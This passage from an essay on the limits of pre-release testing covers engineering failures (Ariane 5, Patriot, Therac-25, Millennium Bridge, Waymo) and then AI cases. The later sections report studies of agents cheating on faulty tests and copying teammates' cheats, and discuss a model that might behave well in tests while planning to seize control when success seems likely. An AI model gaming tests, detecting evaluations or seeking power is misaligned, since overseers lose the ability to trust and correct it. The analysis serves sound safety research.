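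His account explains better than the Board's summary why careful programmers produced a fatal fault. But the disagreement is partly about labels, because the Board had also found that the specification omitted the trajectory and that Ariane 5 did not need the function. Proof would have helped only if someone had supplied the right assumptions, since a flawless proof that used Ariane 4's range of velocities would have shown the same conversion to be safe.

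Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, concludes that the developers reused old requirements rather than old software. He draws on a paper by O'Halloran about the unit's history. The first Ariane 4 units had mechanical gyroscopes. Developers later replaced these with laser gyroscopes and rewrote functions in the programming language Ada, but they kept the calculation that would overflow on Flight 501, although it made little sense with lasers. Ladkin's conclusion fits the rewrite, but the Board describes the software in Ariane 5's unit as practically the same as the version then flying on Ariane 4.

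### Whether written contracts would have prevented the crash

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the fault a "reuse specification error". Their contracts are statements in the code of what a routine requires from its inputs and what it guarantees. The conversion routine's contract would have set a maximum for the horizontal bias, and anyone reusing the routine would have had to check that Ariane 5 stayed within it. Jézéquel and Meyer thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash. The article also promotes Eiffel, a programming language Meyer had designed around such contracts.

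In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the crash. Garlington, who developed flight-control software for military aircraft, doubted that developers who considered an overflow so unlikely would have written the condition. Reviewers might also have missed a violation, because the unit's specification did not include the trajectory. The article's sample contract was also wrongly written as if the number were already an integer, although the failure occurred during the conversion to one. It set no lower limit either, so it would have accepted negative numbers too large in magnitude to convert.

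The errors in the sample are easy to correct. The missing trajectory data is a more serious objection, because nobody could compare a stated maximum with the values Ariane 5 would produce without knowing those values. Contracts would have made the need for this comparison harder to overlook, but they would not have provided the values.

Jézéquel responded that the article had never claimed that contracts were sufficient or necessary. He wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. On the same page of comments, Dewar, an advocate of Ada, observed that almost any extra care at this point, including a systematic code review, would have avoided the crash. He found it unconvincing to credit one particular language.

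Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, answered this kind of objection by saying that checking contracts was a standard part of his method, not a remedy invented after the crash, and that inspection alone would most likely have found the problem. David Gillon replied in the same discussion that the project had reused a whole piece of equipment rather than a single software routine. Its engineers had assumed that the Ariane 4 requirements still applied, and they could have made the same assumption about a contract. Gillon seems right, because the developers had already analysed the limits of the conversion and the project failed to repeat that analysis for the new rocket.

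### One simulated flight

Three of the Board's 14 recommendations directly concerned what to test. The Board asked for a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible and complete simulations before every mission, trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and a review of how well the tests covered existing equipment. Other recommendations would have helped even if the tests had missed the fault. These included switching off alignment after lift-off, checking the range of every variable, and having units keep sending their best estimates after an error.

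ESA acknowledged in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the tests had not been "sufficiently representative". ESA and CNES decided to simulate real trajectories on the inertial unit's electronics and to make successive levels of testing overlap, so that a condition omitted from the unit's tests could still appear in the system tests. By September, the agencies and companies involved had accepted all the recommendations, according to ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996).

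Jézéquel and Meyer said that the crash was "not really" a testing error, since nobody can test everything and the only fully realistic test is a launch. Gérard Brachet, an important figure in the Ariane project, drew a similar lesson, that simulations and ground tests "cannot answer all questions" (quoted in *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture*, 2025). Both statements are true in general, but they don't excuse the failure to test a normal flight on the planned trajectory. That is about the first condition anyone would list, and the engineers did not need to foresee a rare event or an unusual combination of events to include it.

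Le Lann objected to relying on tests of the complete system because reaching the confidence that space agencies require could take decades. This is a good argument about faults that cause a failure once in millions of hours, but the conversion failed every time the software ran with Ariane 5's trajectory, so a single simulated flight with a real unit would probably have revealed it. Flight 501 is therefore good evidence that a clean record doesn't carry over to a new range of inputs, though it gives little support to the claim that some faults can't be found by any practical test.

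Even a clean simulated flight would not have shown that the software had no other faults. Le Lann asked whether experts had found more errors in the rest of the flight software after the accident. Some told him they had, but that none of these errors would have caused a failure. He noted that Ariane 4 had flown very successfully for over ten years despite them.

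## Patriot, Boeing 787 and Therac-25: limits of testing or poorly chosen tests?

Ariane 5's engineers could probably have found the fault with one simulated flight, so it is fair to blame that loss on poorly chosen tests. The same argument could be made about every system that failed after long successful use, since somebody could always have tested the condition that caused the failure. The Patriot missile, the Boeing 787 and the Therac-25 radiation machine are useful cases for judging whether it holds, because investigators or engineers identified which conditions fell outside earlier tests and use.

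### The Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the nearby air base never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to how long the battery had been running. The Army had designed Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries generally stayed in place, and this one had been running for over 100 hours.

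Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates that the stored value was too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, the error in the time was

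360,000 seconds × 2^−20 = 0.3433 seconds.

The computer used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and the radar then searched only the range gate, an area around that point. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
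| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The rounding error was originally harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are short by one part in a million, the difference between them is short by the same proportion, which hardly matters. But when programmers adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion and, according to Skeel, used it in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the accumulated error no longer cancelled out. The earlier software would therefore probably have passed a 100-hour test, but that result would have been no evidence about the version used at Dhahran.

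On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours of running. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that officials had not used the data to work out this limit, because they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

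The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) quotes the Army as saying it attached no significance to the correction because nobody had seen related tracking problems before. The lack of earlier observations was weak evidence, since US commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their batteries for fear of causing a shutdown. Even a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes that critics seriously doubted that Patriots could hit Scuds.

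### The Boeing 787 and the 248-day counter

In a directive in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after being powered continuously for 248 days, and that pilots could then lose control of the aircraft. Each of the four main generator control units contains a software counter that overflows after that time and puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, they would all stop supplying power at the same time, even in flight.

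The FAA does not give the counter's format, but 248 days closely fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second. Such a counter can reach 2^31 − 1, so it overflows after

2^31 / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds = 248.55 days.

The variable was again running time, but a short test would have been even less informative than for Patriot. After four hours, Patriot's range gate would already have shifted by about 10%. The system would still have tracked its target, but testers who measured the shift could have anticipated the failure. The 787's control unit works normally until its counter overflows, so a shorter test would have given no such warning.

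Testing many units at once doesn't help either. A thousand units that each run for six hours accumulate 250 days together, but each counter gets only 0.1% of the way to its limit. Butler and Finelli's calculation divides the testing time among many copies, which assumes that the risk of failure stays constant, but here it jumps from zero to certainty when the counter reaches its limit.

A tester who suspects that the counter will overflow can set it just below its limit and see the fault within seconds. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, but only after the aircraft had been certified and entered service. The FAA mentions no aircraft that had lost power this way. It ordered operators to switch off the power at least every 120 days, which keeps the counter below half its limit, and estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company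 Airplanes* (2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install new software.

### The Therac-25 and the fast typist

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses given to patients between June 1985 and January 1987 by the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gives the most detail on two fatal accidents in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986.

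The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment, and the machine had to place a target and a filter in its path. Without the filter, a beam that strong would give the patient a huge dose.

Most patients at Tyler needed X-rays, so the operator sometimes typed "x" out of habit when she wanted "e" for electrons. With experience, she had become quick at correcting this. Once she had entered a mode, the software spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. If she reached the bottom of the screen, went back to change the mode and returned to the bottom within those eight seconds, one part of the software missed the change while another part acted on it. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready", but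 the beam settings could be wrong for the equipment in its path. The first patient was prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000.

The Tyler clinic had by then treated more than 500 patients on the machine, and Leveson writes that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. By the rule of three, even 30,000 treatments without an overdose would only put the rate below one in 10,000. AECL's safety analysis had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10^-9, but it left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

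Part of the Therac-25's software came from an older machine, the Therac-20, which had the same fault. But the Therac-20 also had independent circuits that prevented the beam from turning on, so the fault did not injure anyone. AECL relied largely on software for these protections in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's clean safety record therefore depended on hardware that the Therac-25 lacked.

The fault had also caused problems on the Therac-20. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses and breakers on the machine sometimes tripped three times a week when new students arrived, and then not at all for months. Leveson and Turner report that after the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the trips to the same bug, which the students triggered by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. The older machine's software had therefore failed many times, but the failures had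 looked like a minor electrical nuisance. The students' case also shows that typing speed, which had triggered the fault for an experienced operator, was not the only thing that mattered.

A different fault caused the last of the six overdoses, in Yakima, Washington. The software added one to a counter on each pass through a set-up routine, and skipped a check of the equipment's position whenever the counter read zero. Leveson and Turner explain that the counter had only one byte, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter read zero, so the software skipped the check.

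### Could the testers have known?

Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, argues that the failure at Dhahran could have been prevented, for example by forcing a restart after 15 hours. This would have worked, but Saǧlam could choose 15 hours only because GAO had already reported that the system failed after about 20. A fair judgement of the testers has to be based on what they knew at the time.

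A condition is known and testable if the people responsible have been told, or have seen, that the system will encounter it, and they can test it. It is conceivable but not selected if testers could have thought of it but spent their time on other conditions. It is not conceived if nobody had the idea, so it could not have appeared on any list of tests. A condition can move between groups as people learn more.

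| Case | Condition | Before any warning | Warning that made it known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | More than 20 hours of running | Conceivable but not selected | Israeli data, 11 February 1991 |
| Boeing 787 | 248 days of continuous power | Conceivable but not selected | Boeing's laboratory test |
| Therac-25 at Tyler | Mode change within eight seconds | Conceivable but not selected | Hospital's investigation, April 1986 |

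Blaming the tests is most convincing for Patriot. Testers didn't need to anticipate the rounding error or the incomplete correction, because leaving the system on for a day would have exposed the result. Before the war, the Army had some excuse for not doing this, since it expected batteries to move every few hours. That excuse became much weaker once the Army had put batteries in permanent positions, and after 11 February it had no excuse. The Army did run an endurance test, but officials reported it only after the war. Ariane 5's trajectory was also a known condition that could have been tested.

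The 787 also supports the objection, because Boeing's engineers found the fault in a laboratory, which shows that testers can select this kind of condition without an accident to guide them. Counters are also easier to list than most conditions, because they are in the source code and each has a fixed limit. Testing every counter at its limit could have exposed the one-byte counter at Yakima too. However, a tester would also have had to put the equipment in the wrong position, since skipping the check does no harm when the position is right.

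The Tyler accidents are harder to judge, though AECL certainly tested badly. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL also had reason to expect fast typing. Before it installed the first machine, operators had complained that entering a prescription took too long, and AECL had added a shortcut that let them copy values by pressing the return key repeatedly.

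But people who knew much more than an ordinary tester also had trouble finding the fault. After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the error message that the operator had seen. After the second, the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. Reproducing the error still took them a great deal of effort, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. An AECL engineer who tried again could not reproduce it until Hager explained that typing speed mattered. Borger, who had heard about the bug, searched for two months before finding it on the Therac-20.

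A tester who triggered the fault would also have needed to measure the beam separately to recognise it. The overdose saturated the machine's sensors, so the display showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 requested. Low-dose messages were routine, and one clinic averaged 40 on some days. When Hager measured the beam, the separate instrument also saturated at first.

Leveson writes that AECL's testing "was not done well", but she also calls the design "untestable", meaning that standard methods would most likely have missed its known errors. Leveson and Turner quote Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration, who thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. Both of Leveson's conclusions seem right. Better testing might have found the fault, but a team could have tested this machine competently and still missed it.

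### How many other guesses were as good?

Without hindsight, testers would have had to guess that how long the system had been running mattered for Patriot and the 787, and that how quickly the operator corrected entries mattered for the Therac-25. The Patriot testers could just as reasonably have worried about heat, sand, radio interference, several missiles arriving at once or a restart during an attack, and the Therac-25 testers about settings left over from the previous patient, a key held down too long or a brief loss of power.

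Suppose testers can name 20 such variables, and that each has an ordinary range and two extremes, one high and one low. The number of tests depends on how many extremes a fault needs at the same time:

| Extremes needed together | Tests to try them all | Time at 100 hours per test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 167 days |
| Two | 760 | 8.7 years |
| Three | 9,120 | 104 years |

With ten systems on test, the team could try each extreme on its own in under three weeks, but trying every combination of three would take more than ten years. A long running time was the only extreme needed to trigger Patriot's fault, since fast ballistic missiles were by then its ordinary targets. A team that systematically tested each extreme would probably have found the fault without special insight, if its high extreme for running time was more than 20 hours. To find the 787's fault, the team would have needed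 to choose an extreme of more than 248 days or set the counter forward.

The fault at Tyler occurred only when the operator made a particular change after the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen and finished it within eight seconds, which is closer to three extremes than to one. Each test would have taken a minute rather than 100 hours, so a team could have run thousands, but they would have varied typing speed only if the team had thought to include it among its 20 variables. The figures also assume that the list of variables is complete and that the extremes are extreme enough, and passing the tests can't confirm either assumption.

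Someone could have imagined each of these conditions, but three explained cases cannot show that unimaginable conditions are rare. Investigators can describe the cause of a failure only after they have found it, and by then almost any condition seems like something a tester could have tried. A condition that nobody has thought of is missing from lists of both tests and past failures until it causes harm. Some conditions cannot exist before release, so no test done before then could include them.

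Whether the testers are to blame is also a separate question from whether to approve a release. Patriot would pass the tests of a careless team that never considered running time, and those of a careful team that considered it but used its limited time to test for heat and interference. The careful team deserves less blame, but its results are no better as evidence of how the system will behave in its hundredth hour of operation.

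## Conditions that first arise in deployment

Some conditions exist only because a system is in use, and these are often the hardest new conditions to test. The Army could have left a Patriot battery running for 100 hours before the war, but a company can't find out how a billion people will use its chat model without releasing it.

### How release creates new conditions

The number of users can itself make an answer wrong. Suppose the chat model recommends a quiet beach. The answer is right when a tester asks, but if 100,000 people get the same answer on one weekend and follow it, the beach will be crowded. Graders who checked each answer separately would have passed them all.

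Copies of a model can also affect one another, as when one agent builds on code that another wrote. People adapt too, and someone who finds a way around the safeguards can post it online for thousands of others. Developers connect the model to new tools, such as the email accounts in the earlier example. A model that learned from its users would gradually become different from the one the testers examined.

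The earlier formulas gave each case c a fixed failure probability, f(c). Here the probability also depends on conditions such as the number N of people using the system at once, so we write it as f(c, N). Testers who try one case at a time measure only f(c, 1).

Records of past use don't capture conditions that first arise in deployment, because the records come from an earlier system and its scale of use. When OpenAI has a new model reply to old conversations, the users wrote all their messages in response to the old model, before they had learned what the new one could do.

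### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed that day, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. When crowded, the bridge swayed sideways so much that people held on to the balustrades. The swaying died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed two days later.

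Arup found that when the deck moves sideways, the people walking on it push it, on average, in the direction it is already going. The faster it moves, the harder they push. This counteracts damping, the friction-like effect that makes a vibration die out. If the empty bridge has damping c₀ and each walker removes an average amount s, the damping with N walkers is

c = c₀ − N × s, which reaches zero when N = c₀ / s.

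Below this critical number, a small sway dies out. Above it, the sway grows until people can no longer walk normally.

Arup confirmed this with its own employees. Abdulrehem and Ott (2008), in *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge*, describe how the firm sent them onto the bridge in successive groups while an instrument recorded the sideways acceleration. The strong swaying began abruptly as the number of walkers rose, and Arup quickly cleared the bridge. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) puts the critical number at about 165, which gives these values:

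| Walkers | Damping, as a share of the empty bridge's | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Dies out |
| 80 | 52% | Dies out |
| 150 | 9% | Dies out slowly |
| 180 | −9% | Grows |

Suppose engineers had sent 100 people across the bridge 10,000 times before the opening without trouble. The rule of three would put the chance of dangerous swaying below 0.03% for a crossing by 100 people, but it would give no bound for 200. A test with slightly more than the critical number of walkers might also have missed the problem. Low and Burnton report in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* that the swaying in Arup's tests did not always start as soon as there were enough walkers. It seemed to need a trigger, possibly wind.

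Engineers could have estimated the critical number of walkers without reaching it by timing how long sway from a push to the deck takes to die away. With 80 walkers on the bridge, the ordinary sway is still small, but sway from a push would take about twice as long to die away as on an empty bridge. Testers can similarly use near misses to forecast a chat model's failures. But the engineers would first have had to suspect that walkers reduce damping.

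Some people had reason to suspect that a crowd could make the Millennium Bridge sway. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) lists about 30 bridges that have swayed under crowds, including a German footbridge reported in 1972. According to Arup's engineers, few of these cases had been widely published, so most bridge designers didn't know about them. The condition was new to this bridge but had occurred on others, and a few hundred volunteers could have created it before the opening. The Millennium Bridge is good evidence that tests below a threshold can miss a failure, but not that testing above the threshold was impossible.

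Researchers still disagree about why walkers push the bridge. Arup's engineers thought that people fell into step with its movement, and Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005) developed a mathematical account of how a crowd could do so. Belykh and colleagues argue that the swaying starts first and causes people to walk in step. In their account, people trying to keep their balance push the bridge on average, even if each keeps to their own rhythm. The bridge became unstable in their simulations of all three kinds of crowd, including one that could not fall into step.

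The disagreement affects which bridges engineers should worry about. Belykh and colleagues warn that a bridge that takes 2.5 seconds to sway from side to side and back may be unsafe. It would seem safe if people had to match the bridge's rhythm, because hardly anyone walks that slowly. The Millennium Bridge's central span swayed about once every two seconds on its opening day, which suggests the researchers are right to worry about slow swaying.

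Arup could calculate a worst case for its repair. It designed 37 large dampers for a crowd of two people per square metre, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day. Above about 1.8, people are packed too tightly to walk freely, so they push the bridge less. The number of people or programs that can use an AI model at once has no such natural limit.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

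Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car can request confirmation of an uncertain choice from a person in a remote centre, and too many cars sent requests at once. The requests formed a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

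*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo's own data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The surge of requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders trying to clear the streets, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

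A simple model shows how the size of a fleet can cause such a backlog. Suppose m cars are in the blackout, each drives for an average time T before it needs an answer, and the staff can answer C requests an hour. If m / T is less than C, the staff can keep up. If it is more, they answer C requests an hour, and each car alternates between driving for T and waiting for an average time W. Once the queue settles,

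C = m / (T + W), so W = m / C − T.

The table uses invented figures, with T at 30 minutes and C at 600 requests an hour.

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per hour if nobody waits | Average wait | Share of cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 200 | 400 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 400 | 800 | 10 minutes | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 70 minutes | 70% |

The cars and staff perform equally well in every row. Like the bridge, the system has a threshold, and an outage affecting 200 cars gives little sign of what will happen with 1,000. Waymo says it introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages.

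The 7,000 crossings are good evidence about how one car handles one dark signal, but the failure came from many cars needing help at the same time. More crossings by single cars would not have revealed it, and neither would Waymo's crash record, since a car that stops and waits hasn't crashed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

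Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested this kind of overload as one possible cause. Smith also noticed that some of the cars were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Critics said Waymo should have anticipated the problem. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Smith and a colleague had also called for emergency plans that accounted for remote staff being overwhelmed. The criticism seems fair because, although Waymo couldn't black out a city as a test, it could have sent its staff 1,000 simulated requests and measured how long they took to answer.

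Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This change addresses one combination of conditions, but it would not have helped after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo's cars became stranded in heavy traffic after the display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

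### Teams of AI agents

Agents that work together create conditions for one another, so a developer who tests them one at a time may miss how they behave as a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams achieved business goals better but followed ethical rules less well.

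Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In their main experiments, each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model from Anthropic. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Even treating the fewest patients needed to catch 95% of cases, 27 of the 100 in the test, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, at $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged.

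The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted the result of either task from tests of single agents or from the result of the other task.

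Because the two goals conflict, a lower safety score partly means a team gave more weight to cost. But the transcripts suggest the teams did not always make this choice deliberately. Agents in teams tended to concentrate on their own parts of the program. They tested the whole program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. On the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker on the news task. A language model labelled the transcripts after being told how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels.

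Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may need different remedies.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how one agent's cheating affects others. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could honestly accept the failure or report the bad test, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy it, which the instructions forbade.

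Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12% rather than 30%.

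Team size had little effect by itself. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and two of 159 did in teams of 256. But a larger team is more likely to contain an agent that cheats first, which others can then copy. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of cheating, a test of one agent will probably find no cheating, but a team of 256 has a 92% chance of containing at least one agent that cheats.

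These results don't apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Still, a developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

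*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer threshold in group size. In its game, pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same word from two options, until the whole group settles on one. For one pair of words, simulated groups based on a GPT model settled on one particular word in 63% of runs when small and in every run when large. For another pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

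The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Tests on groups of 24 could therefore have misled testers about how thousands of agents would behave. The researchers simulated the larger groups using probabilities measured from the models, and choosing a word in a game is much simpler than real work. Other group effects change more gradually. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500.

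### Models that keep learning after the test

Developers normally fix a model's weights before testing it, so until the next update, users get the same model that the testers examined. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models changed their weights continuously as they learned from users. According to the essay, frontier models did not yet do this at scale in January 2026.

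Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may become more likely to give in to anyone who objects. Its earlier refusal test results would then no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody had attacked it.

Suppose a model that keeps learning after release has a failure rate of one in a million when it passes its tests, and the rate doubles every month. After a year it is 4,096 in a million, or about 0.4%. At a billion queries a day, failures rise from 1,000 a day to about 4 million. Larger tests before release would have measured the initial rate more precisely, but they would not have shown that it would rise.

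Testing the model repeatedly would help, but a model that learned from every conversation would also learn from the tests, and might become better at passing them without becoming safer. The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before someone must retest it, keeping records of what it learns, and separating the parts responsible for safety from the parts that learn. It says that none of these ideas is fully developed. A limit on drift would be useful only if developers could measure drift in a way that tracked dangerous behaviour, since a small change to the weights might greatly change how the model responds to one kind of request.

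Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed, as it did in Vaid's experiments, where what agents read could turn rare cheating into near-universal cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting afresh therefore removed most of the effect, but agents that do long tasks depend on what they remember.

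### Opportunities that nobody can safely offer

Testers can foresee some conditions but cannot create them safely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the most serious case in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Suppose developers want to know whether a model would take a real opportunity to gain power, for example by seizing control of the computers that run it. If they provide that opportunity and the model takes it, the test itself causes the disaster they wanted to prevent. A fake opportunity avoids this danger, but the model may recognise that it is fake. Developers therefore have to infer what the model would do in dangerous situations from what it does in safe ones, where it has no real chance of gaining power.

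Developers could have a model that would never seize control, or one that would do so only if it predicted that it would succeed. If the second model correctly predicts that any attempt during the tests would fail, both models pass every time. A million passes would then be no reason to think that the developers have the first model rather than the second.

One reply is that developers can make fake opportunities realistic enough to be convincing. How convincing they have to be depends on what the model stands to gain and lose. Suppose it gains G by taking a real opportunity, loses L if it falls for a fake one, and thinks the opportunity is real with probability q. A model that simply weighed these against each other would act if

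q × G > (1 − q) × L, or q > L / (G + L).

If L is nine times G, the model acts only when it is more than 90% sure that the opportunity is real. It would then pass a simulation that it thought was 80% likely to be real, but act on a real opportunity that it was 95% sure about. Another model could barely tell OpenAI's best simulations of coding work from real work, but those simulations reproduced ordinary tasks. An unguarded way to take control of a company's computers is suspicious in itself, because a careful developer would be unlikely to leave one open.

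If capabilities and warning signs both grow gradually, developers can watch each new model for small signs of trouble and never have to extrapolate far. But a model that acts only when it expects to succeed could behave well through many small increases in capability and then change abruptly, as the Millennium Bridge did when Arup added walkers a group at a time. Developers would need to measure something that changes before the behaviour does, like the bridge's damping. A model's written reasoning might serve, as long as the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. Releasing a model in stages has the same limitation if the dangerous opportunity exists only at full scale.

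Developers can also learn from smaller opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to cheat on a test or use a password without permission. If a model takes them, its developers have good reason to expect worse behavior when more is at stake. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the simulated hacking exercises were useful evidence of this kind, though the model may have detected signs that the exercises were simulated.

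Declining a small opportunity to misbehave is weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have decided that the reward wasn't worth the risk. The evidence is stronger if the model also declines when the reward is large, the chance of being caught seems low and it shows no sign of suspecting a test. Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He proposes studying in depth how good behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another, and checking separately that a model isn't behaving well only to mislead its testers. Testers could then predict its behaviour in dangerous situations from an understanding of why it behaves well, in addition to how often it has done so.

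## From passed tests to a mistaken decision to deploy

Developers who can't fully explain why a system behaves well still have to decide whether to release it, and passed tests may be most of the evidence they have. The usual reasoning has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system passed its tests | A record of every attempt, and graders that recognise the failures |
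| The tests represent actual use | How often each condition occurs in use, and tests that meet it about as often in a realistic environment |
| So failures in use are rare | Enough independent tests for the failure rate that matters |
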